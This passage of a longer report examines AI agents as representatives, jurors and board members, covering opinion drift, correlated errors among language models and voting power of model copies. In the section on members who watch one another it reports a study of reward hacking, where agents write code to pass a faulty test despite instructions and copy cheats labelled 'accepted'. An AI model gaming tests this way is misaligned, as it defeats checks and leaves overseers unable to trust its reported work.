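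Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions either. Low and colleagues suspect that a model's own view of a topic was replacing the information the agent had about its user. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, though, and people who ask for an interview may already have stronger or more unusual views.

The group statements were vague. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten discussions and had two language models score the results. Habermolt's statements represented the agents best but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A score of 2 means a statement gives a direction without specifying who should do what.

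A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the two judges disagreed about whether its statements represented the agents. One judge preferred them to an ordinary summary in 26% of clear comparisons, and the other in 87%. The evidence that specific statements lose the agents' support therefore comes mostly from one judge, and the researchers did not ask the users.

Of 91 people whose Habermolt agent had posted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Users' complaints were often about exaggeration. One user changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. Habermolt instructs agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedges such as "however", which probably contributed to the exaggeration. Another user objected to a passage full of jargon, saying, "I don't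 even know what this is saying."

Rewriting did not always help. One user pointed out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. About half of the complaints followed an email that drew attention to risky opinions, so the complaints do not show how often agents misrepresent people in general.

Correcting the agent's memory also doesn't fix opinions it has already given, only future ones. The user has to find and fix each old opinion by hand, and there are more to fix if the agent has joined many discussions.

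The platform also cannot distinguish between a user who is correcting a mistake and one who has changed their mind. This difference matters in an assembly because a change of mind may mean that the discussion has worked.

### Whether agents change their minds for good reasons

Low and colleagues did not directly measure how faithfully the agents represented their users, or whether the agents changed position for reasons their users would accept. The similar opinions suggest the agents drifted towards one another's views. Discussion probably did not cause this, because each agent wrote its opinion from memory alone.

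Other researchers have studied agents that do talk to one another. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens studied and debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 59.3% before the final three-day session and 59.2% after it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents and had them debate the same question in groups of six. With all six models the researchers tried, the agents ended up with a majority for stopping construction.

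The agents often changed sides without being persuaded by anyone. In debates on other Korean policy questions, between 35% and 50% of them switched over three rounds. With five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions even when each agent could see only its own messages.

In the reactor study, the researchers also showed agents an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% switched when a label attributed the argument to the agent's own earlier message. Fewer switched when the label attributed it to another participant than when it had no label. Few people would want a representative that discounts its opponents' arguments but usually gives in to those it believes it has already made.

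These agents knew only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, so an agent that has interviewed its user might do better. The discussions were also much less extensive than the real panel's three-day session.

AI agents can also lose information when they deliberate. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a starting position and some of the facts about a moral dilemma or news story. After three rounds, groups running on GPT-4.1 had dropped up to 72% of the facts that mattered most, while groups running on Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had lost between 22% and 38%. The agents agreed more over time, and their final positions stayed close to the underlying model's own leaning. An assembly of such agents could reach a consensus partly because the facts behind its members' disagreement were lost during the discussion.

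How firmly an agent holds its position depends on the model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) put ten agents with firmly opposed views into a discussion. Those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two camps, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their positions under pressure from the others. Two people with identical views could therefore have agents that differ greatly in how firmly they defend those views.

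Designers can prevent drift by tying an agent to a fixed position. Jang and colleagues found that agents changed sides far less when a single line reminded them of their starting position. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) goes further and ties each lawmaker's agent to how that lawmaker voted. This suits a lawmaker who has already decided, but members of an assembly decide after the discussion, which cannot affect the vote of an agent with a fixed position.

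A better representative might bring the strongest opposing argument back to its user and ask whether it changes their mind. Habermolt's weekly email could include these questions, but judging by its users' record, most would probably go unanswered.

### Misleading your own representative

People may also have reasons not to tell their agent everything. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each use an AI representative to settle a joint question. Each person has a preferred answer, which is a number, and the AI starts with a guess about what people in general want. Each person chooses a share *a*, between 0 and 1, of their preference to reveal. In the simplest version of the model:

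Agent's position = *a* × person's preference + (1 − *a*) × AI's starting guess

The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants to keep their total loss small:

Loss = (preference − decision)² + cost of revealing *a*

The cost covers the time and loss of privacy involved in explaining oneself. It rises steeply as *a* approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

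The table compares two people who both want 3 with two who want opposite things. The AI's starting guess is 0, and the cost is −ln(1 − *a*), the formula Chen and colleagues use in their simulations. In both cases, neither person can do better by changing only their own share.

| | Both want 3 | One wants 3, the other −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share each person reveals | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Agents' positions | 2 and 2 | About 2.7 and −2.7 |
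| Decision through agents | 2 | 0 |
| Decision if both speak for themselves | 3 | 0 |
| Cost of revealing, each | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The two people who agree get a worse decision than if they had spoken for themselves. Each relies on the other to inform the AI, so both reveal too little, and the decision stays closer to the AI's guess than either wants. If they could decide together in advance how much to reveal, each would reveal about 76% and the decision would be about 2.3.

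The opponents reveal more because each fears that the other could otherwise move the decision to about 1.2 in their own favour. Their efforts cancel out, so the decision is 0, as it would have been if both had said nothing.

AI representation can still be worthwhile in this model if attending in person is burdensome enough. The two who agree each lose about 2.1 in total when agents represent them, so they gain only if the burden of attending would be greater than that for each of them.

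The model covers withholding information but not lying. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies software that learns to play repeated games for its users, as in online auctions, and finds that users generally have an incentive to give their own agents false information. Averaging gives members of an assembly a similar incentive to lie. If one member wants 3 and another wants 0, honest reports average 1.5. The first member can get 3 by claiming to want 6, unless the second responds by claiming −6.

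Habermolt ranks statements instead of averaging numbers, so an extreme claim has less direct effect. A user could still tell their agent to rank the strongest rival to their preferred statement last.

### Loud agents and satisfied users

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents representing invented people divided a budget among four priorities for AI safety. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent gave exact figures, and honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents also had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later.

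An agent's influence also depended on its model. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most and those on Mistral Large the least. Members with equal votes could therefore have unequal influence if some chose a better model or wrote better instructions.

The same researchers asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting such a budget. Each person spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the budget. They considered being represented about as fair as speaking for themselves, and generally felt that their agent had described their opinions accurately, though one wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled".

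The participants' own preferences also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. This suggests that people can change their minds without speaking. But the participants gave ratings during the discussion, so they were presumably following it, unlike a Habermolt user whose agent joins a discussion without telling them. All the other speakers were AI agents. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, opinion split evenly.

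### Three chatbots on a jury

On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. Law students argued the case of Henry Justus, a fictional Black 17-year-old accused of helping to rob a white schoolmate by standing behind the victim in a threatening way. The chatbots received the testimony and arguments as text in real time, then deliberated in front of the audience.

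According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT at first leaned towards a conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok was "torn". After several rounds, all three voted not guilty because the prosecution had not proved that the defendant, Justus, shared the robber's intent.

Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial and acted as judge, had defended the teenager in the real case that inspired it. The real judge convicted quickly, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The different verdicts do not show who was right, because Kennedy had fictionalised the case, and the chatbots heard it only once and never saw the real witnesses.

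ChatGPT gave a reason for changing sides that a human juror could accept. But it might also have changed sides if it had only reread its own notes, as many of Jang and colleagues' agents did, and a single trial cannot rule this out.

AI jurors can be less flexible. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve agents play the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one man gradually persuades the other eleven. The jury failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs, and a minority almost never won over the majority.

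Observers in North Carolina had several objections:

- Eisha Jain, a law professor, called the idea "absolutely dystopian". Human jurors draw on their own lives, for example by remembering how they made decisions at 15. She also doubted that an AI jury would ever acquit someone because the case did not belong in a criminal court, a power that lets juries check the government.
- Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher, noticed that chatbots gave confidence scores of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. Someone who is only 55% sure of guilt has a reasonable doubt and should acquit. He also thought it unsettled whether such models have any picture of the world about which they could be sure.
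- People in the audience pointed out that the chatbots could not see a witness's body language, as Landymore reports in *Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT, Grok*.

Eric Muller, another law professor, warned against treating these objections as a list of problems to fix. He wrote that developers could add a video feed and invent life stories for the chatbots, and that such improvements would gradually bring technology into the jury box.

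Experiments can test the objections about accuracy. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which AI jurors in sexual assault cases were more consistent than humans and needed more evidence to convict, but had many of the same biases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that AI jurors stuck to early impressions and favoured defendants they had an affinity for.

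Kennedy's own objection would apply even to a flawless AI juror, because he thinks people whose liberty is at stake want and need other people to judge them.

### Being heard and giving reasons

The best argument for AI representatives, as for AI proxies that only vote, is that most people are absent from most decisions that affect them. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a tenants' committee considering a rent increase while most tenants are elsewhere. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that reads and votes on each proposed law, in the hope of making direct democracy practical.

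Human assemblies are also unequal, since confident and high-status members tend to speak more and have more influence. Anthis and colleagues gave every agent one message per round and an alias, which removes some of these advantages. An agent can also speak for someone who works nights or is afraid to contradict a landlord.

The case against AI representatives starts from the claim that people on the losing side accept an assembly's decision because they could put their reasons to the other members, who had to listen and answer, and because they heard why the others disagreed. If agents do all the talking, the losing side learns only the result, and the winning side hasn't had to justify itself to anyone.

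Discussion also shapes what people want. In a seminar described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, the researcher Manon Revel argues that preferences depend on the setting in which people form them, and warns of binding decisions made without reflection. An agent that accurately reports what its user thought before a discussion may represent an opinion the user would have dropped during it.

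Members of an assembly also usually have to live with what they decide, which gives them a reason to be careful. The agent does not pay the higher rent, but its user does, so the user still has some reason to care what the agent supports. That reason is weaker if the user never learns what the agent supported. Lavi accepts that people may answer capriciously when they are not responsible for the consequences of their opinions.

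People may also become worse at deliberating if they stop doing it. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) treats deliberation as a skill that needs practice, and uses AI to help people practise. Users draft a policy, hear recordings of real people who would support or oppose it, and revise it. Among 44 students, those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted level of support.

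The two sides would count a quorum differently. Suppose an assembly of 100 members has a quorum of 40, and ten members attend, along with agents for 30 absent members. The decision may reflect more members' views than if the ten had met alone, but only those ten people would have heard the debate, and the agents could outvote them every time. An assembly that values the exchange of reasons could let agents speak for absent members without counting the agents towards the quorum or letting them vote. Robert's Rules of Order similarly discourages human proxies.

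The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes an assembly in Seoul that tried a version of this. Organisers randomly chose 50 residents of one district to deliberate on climate policy. Other citizens submitted opinions through a website, where AI helped them express their views clearly, identified widely shared views and summarised them for the 50 members. This let absent citizens contribute while leaving the deliberation to people. The summary could omit an unusual but important objection, as Jarrett and colleagues' mediator tended to, so members would need access to the original submissions.

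## Panels of language models: how many independent votes they contain

A group's majority vote can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. In his theorem, an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

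Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases, and exactly two in 44.1%. With nine voters, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If AI members were like these voters, an organisation could keep adding cheap ones until its decisions were almost always correct.

The reasoning fails if the voters are not independent, because one voter's mistake then makes the others' mistakes more likely. If identical voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, whether there are three voters or three hundred.

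### The formula for effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a given group of correlated ones. For *n* voters whose errors all have the same correlation *r*, it is:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of the vote count. Correlation between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the group's vote share varies as much as that of a smaller group of independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this result to statistical work on voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992.

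However large the group becomes, its effective number of votes never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between members. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand members with a correlation of only 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

The effective number does not determine how often the majority is right. That also depends on how often all the voters fail together, which correlations between pairs leave open. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, fills the gap with a beta-binomial model, in which some questions are harder than others for everyone. If each of three voters is right with probability *p*, the model gives:

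Majority accuracy = p(p + r(1 − p))(3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r)

The table applies both formulas to three voters who are each right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 72.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 70% | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.4, voting loses most of its benefit, and the three voters are unanimously wrong more than four times as often as independent voters would be.

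A large group can still find the right answer when its members' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* proves that if the typical member is more likely right than wrong on every question, the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly than with independent votes. Voting fails on questions that lead most members to the same wrong answer, and adding members with the same weakness makes that answer more likely to win.

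### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent language models are of one another. The panel had nine models, two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers. For the first three datasets, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

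On MNLI, the average error correlation between two models was 0.391. According to the formula, nine models with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. Five of the models provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine.

Kohli also simulated panels in which each model kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. The real majority vote did much worse than the simulated ones, and on three of the four datasets it did worse than the best single model.

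| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine models agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Changing the wording of the instructions or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

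Kohli found that giving better models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority vote and the one expected if the models were independent. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy on questions with known answers, and also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from the pattern of agreement.

Weighting only shifts influence among the votes, so it could not have produced the right answer on the 51 MNLI questions that every model got wrong. Another method that accounted for the correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

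Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable minority opinions, since people often disagree about these questions. But even on the questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

A much larger panel did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used the same three kinds of language question and found that 32 models together supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

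### Law, forecasts and shares

Models also err together on legal questions, which are closer to a board's work than judging whether one sentence contradicts another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

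The majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The average model was right on about 75%, and 15 independent models with that accuracy would have had a correct majority on roughly 98%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one was right.

A few of these questions referred to a document that the models did not have, or to court rulings that may have been too recent for their training data, which would explain why the models failed together on them. A board that gives all its AI members the same incomplete papers can expect them to fail together too.

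Zhang recorded daily buy or sell recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a recommendation on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone.

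Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average error correlation was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The correlation somewhat exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

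### Copies of one model and models from different makers

Several copies of one model amount to little more than one independent vote. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model voted on every item four times, with some randomness in its answers for three of those votes.

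Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean correlation of 0.84. Votes by openly downloadable models from different families had average correlations of 0.58 to 0.60. These correlations are between the hidden tendencies behind the yes-or-no votes, so they are usually higher than Kohli's, which compare the errors directly. Taking the majority of three votes by the same model hardly improved the result.

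Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes only its random mistakes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on three quarters of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One copy is right on 70% of questions. A very large panel of copies, deciding by majority vote, is right on 75%, because it gets almost all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the others wrong.

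Giving copies of one model different instructions only sometimes makes their votes more independent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared copies of one model acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Across all the tests, the error correlation was 0.858 between the advocate and the expert, and 0.516 between the sceptic and the advocate. The correlation between the sceptic and the advocate ranged from 0.288 on one dataset to 0.983 on another. An organisation that instructs one copy to be sceptical may therefore gain a useful dissenter on some subjects but only a duplicate vote on others.

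Using models from different makers helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. For the 349 models on another leaderboard, this rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

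Models from the same maker, or built on the same design, made the same errors more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different makers. As AI improves, panels may therefore become less varied, even though each voter is better.

Whether two models share a maker is also a poor predictor of whether they will make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same maker had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different makers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from the Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

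### From accuracy to power

Many board decisions, such as whether to raise pay or dividends, have no correct answer. The vote then determines who gets their way, and copies of the same model that vote together can have far more power than their share of the seats suggests.

Suppose a board has nine seats, everyone attends, and five votes decide. If eight members vote at random, the ninth is on the winning side 63.7% of the time. If four members are instead copies of one model that always vote the same way, and the five humans vote at random, the copies lose only when all five humans oppose them. That happens one time in 32, so the copies are on the winning side 96.9% of the time.

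| Copies voting together | Humans voting at random | Copies get their way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 63.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 77.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 89.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% |

The copies gain influence that the humans lose. On the board with four copies, a human's vote changes the result only when the other four humans all oppose the copies, which happens one time in 16. Each human is on the winning side 53.1% of the time, and someone without a vote would agree with the result almost as often, 50% of the time.

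Real directors do not vote at random, and five humans who agree can outvote four copies. But if the humans are divided, the copies need only one human's vote for a majority. Absences make the copies stronger. If one human is away and a motion needs a majority of those present, the four copies can block anything the other four members want. If the quorum is five and the AI members count towards it, the copies can hold a valid meeting with a single human and pass any motion over that person's objection.

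The copies vote together without coordinating because they read the same papers and reach the same conclusion, unless their instructions differ enough to change it. The effect was even stronger in Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum, which cast its whole block for whichever option won among its agents. Whoever writes the copies' shared instructions or updates their model can also change all four votes at once, which makes the operator an attractive target for capture.

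### Members who watch one another

Most measurements of effective votes come from models that answered separately. Board members see how the others behave and what the chair allows, which can make AI members more alike.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between AI agents. About 20,000 agents, running on six commercial models, had to solve programming problems. One of the automatic tests was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. Agents were told not to bypass the tests and to stop and report any task that could not be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

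When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, which labelled each program "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid next kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised it, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer correctly rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated. The record may have shown agents a method that worked, as well as implying that they were allowed to use it.

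A warning worked well if it came early. After an honest colleague pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the record already listed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem no agent in the networks cheated, so the cheating did not always persist.

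Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the other experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures are weak evidence about models in general.

Copying a trick that makes a program pass is also closer to copying a breach of board procedure than to adopting a colleague's opinion of a merger. If the minutes show that the board accepted a payment above an agent's spending limit, other AI members may treat the limit as optional. A board could reduce this risk by keeping ballots sealed until everyone has voted and by circulating objections before the chair accepts anything. It should also correct the record when it finds a breach, though Vaid's results suggest that a correction alone will not stop every AI member from copying it.

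### Human directors err together too

A supporter of AI members could fairly reply that human directors are not independent either. They read the same papers, often have similar careers and may owe their seats to the same person. If human boards contain only two or three effective votes, a panel of models may be no worse.

Kohli estimated that human annotators answering the same language questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But Kohli drew ten answers to each question at random from the pool of 100, so the calculation accounts for some questions being hard for everyone but misses mistakes that particular people share because of their background. It therefore probably overstates the humans' effective votes.

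Spiro cites earlier research that typically found error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Nine people would be worth 5.0 effective votes at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.6 at 0.3. The lower figure is not much higher than the one for Kohli's nine models. Neither comparison involves company directors, who discuss a decision before they vote and may be more alike than strangers on a forecasting website.

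People and models may share the same mistakes. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community overestimated and underestimated events in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that models learned these biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five subject areas. In Zhang's study, Zhang leaned more towards buying than any other person, with 830 buys in 833 calls.

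Human members can also lose their independence by consulting AI. If five directors ask the same model about a proposal before the meeting, they may all repeat its mistake. Spiro looked for this effect among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's launch and did not find it. But these skilled forecasters were far more accurate than the models, and the study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect.

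The reply weakens the claim that AI panels are uniquely prone to shared error. But it does not support filling several seats with copies of one model, because in Li and Hai's results, copies were much closer to a single voter than any of these groups of people were.

### Choosing models that make different mistakes

An organisation that wants several AI members can choose models that make different errors. Taking the strongest model from each maker may not achieve this. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven makers, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

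*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that some panels could gain both accuracy and effective votes by replacing at most two members. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker model can improve a panel if it catches mistakes that the stronger ones share.

To choose a panel this way, an organisation needs past questions with known answers. A grants committee could use old applications whose results it now knows, but it has no record of how rejected projects would have turned out. A board deciding on a merger has few comparable cases. Correlations between models' errors also vary by subject, so models that make different mistakes about contracts may make the same mistakes about cybersecurity.

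Using a variety of current models can reduce a committee's errors only so far. Li and Hai calculated how often the majority of an infinitely large committee would be wrong if each model were right 80% of the time. For most of the correlations they measured between openly available models from different families, the majority would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

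### Raising the threshold

An organisation can require more votes in favour when a bad approval would do more harm than a missed opportunity. Li and Hai tested this with committees of three to nine voters. They used half of the items to estimate the models' errors and chose, for each committee, the number of required approvals that should minimise the total harm from both kinds of mistake. They then checked the result on the other half.

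The chosen thresholds reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the costs and the models' error rates, while treating their errors as independent. Accounting for correlation between errors produced the rest and changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases.

Requiring unanimity is not always safest. If models share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes from nine models can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than an eight-to-one vote. One of nine imperfect voters will usually object to a good proposal by mistake, whereas a proposal that exploits a weakness they share may draw no objections.

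Higher thresholds can also increase the power of a block. If a nine-seat board requires six votes instead of five, four copies need the support of two humans to pass a motion. But they can block any motion by themselves, because the five humans are one vote short. A threshold of seven gives the same veto to three copies. A higher threshold suits decisions that should be hard to make, such as selling a company, but is dangerous if the board must act to prevent harm.

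The board could instead require both an overall majority and a majority of its human members. Four copies would then need three of the five humans to pass a motion. They could still block a motion that up to four humans supported, since it would need five votes overall. The board could remove that veto only by letting a human majority decide alone, which would in effect make the AI members advisers.

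### One vote per model, and caps on AI votes

Giving all copies of a model a single vote removes the most obvious reason a panel appears to have more independent votes than it does. This helps even a board that cares only about accuracy. When correlations differ between pairs of members, the effective number of votes is the square of the number of members divided by the sum of all entries in their correlation matrix, including the 1 for each member's correlation with itself.

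Take five humans whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and with an AI system, and suppose everyone is equally accurate.

| Members | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| Five humans | 2.78 |
| Five humans and one AI | 3.00 |
| Five humans and four identical copies of that AI | 2.45 |

The first AI member adds information, but adding three more copies leaves the board worse informed than the humans were alone, because the copies outweigh votes that carry more independent information. The copies could still improve the decision if they were much more accurate than the humans, but then the board could openly give one AI member extra weight instead of seating it four times.

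A rule of one vote per model needs a definition of a model, and operators have a reason to look for loopholes in it. They could train a copy slightly further and register it as a new model, or use two versions from the same maker. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection between the models. An organisation could test for copies by giving candidates the same difficult questions and comparing their wrong answers, but an operator who expected the test could make a copy answer differently until it had a seat.

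The rule also overcounts models that are different, since Kohli's nine models would receive nine votes for about two votes' worth of information. A cap on the total voting power of all AI members deals with both this problem and undisclosed copies, as long as the organisation can tell which members are AI systems. That is easy on a board with named seats but hard in a DAO, where Event Horizon struggled to identify fake accounts.

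A cap must also be lower than one might expect. If AI systems are limited to a third of the seats on a board of nine, three copies voting together still get their way 89.1% of the time when the humans vote at random. In a large electorate, even a smaller share can have more power, because random votes nearly cancel out. If 900 of 1,000 equal voters choose at random and the other 100 are copies that vote together, the copies win more than 99.9% of the time.

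Large groups of people rarely split so evenly, and 100 copies would not change a vote that the others decided by 600 to 300. A cap therefore protects clear majorities but not close ones. An organisation worried about close votes could add a rule that a motion fails, or returns for a second vote, whenever the AI votes decided the result. People would then have to settle close questions themselves, because the AI votes could no longer decide them.

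## Whether an AI could have its own claim to a vote

Most supporters of AI votes argue that these votes would help people, for example by representing absent members. Some philosophers ask instead whether a community could ever owe an AI system a vote for the system's own sake, as it owes one to an adult citizen. If so, excluding the system would wrong it, even if nobody else gained from its vote.

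*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI named Emma, who has a mind much like an ordinary adult's and has to live under laws and rules that others make. She cannot vote, own property or choose to sign a contract. OpenMind, the fictional company behind her, does not let her develop political views because it does not want to anger its users.

No known system resembles Emma. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), current AI systems could have interests that matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

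### Affected by a decision or subject to it

Political theorists have two main principles for deciding who belongs to the demos, the group entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a town lets a factory pollute a river, villagers downstream have a claim to take part in that decision even though they live outside the town. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who has to obey the rules should have a say. This supports including a foreigner who lives in the town, but not the villagers downstream.

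In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) apply both principles to AI. They assume that an AI similar to humans in every way that matters to democracy would belong in the demos, then ask which similarities matter.

The right relation to the community is the easiest condition for an AI to meet. A law that restricts the use of a chess program interferes with the program's goal, so in a thin sense it affects the program's interests. The all-affected principle would then seem to give the program a vote. But viruses and trees have interests in the same sense, and hardly anyone wants to give them a vote.

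The all-subjected principle is also easy to satisfy on its simplest reading, which is that an entity is subject to the law if it has legal duties. Only legal persons have legal duties, but legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand did with a river. An AI might not need a legislature's help if it could take control of a company, as Lynn LoPucki thinks software could. On this reading, an AI's claim to a vote would depend on company law that wasn't written to decide who should vote.

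### Interests that matter

Supporters of the all-affected principle can exclude viruses and chess programs by counting only the interests of beings with minds. They then have to decide how much mental capacity a being needs. Some theorists count only an interest in leading an autonomous life, which requires the ability to make and revise long-term plans. On this view, a future AI with that ability would qualify.

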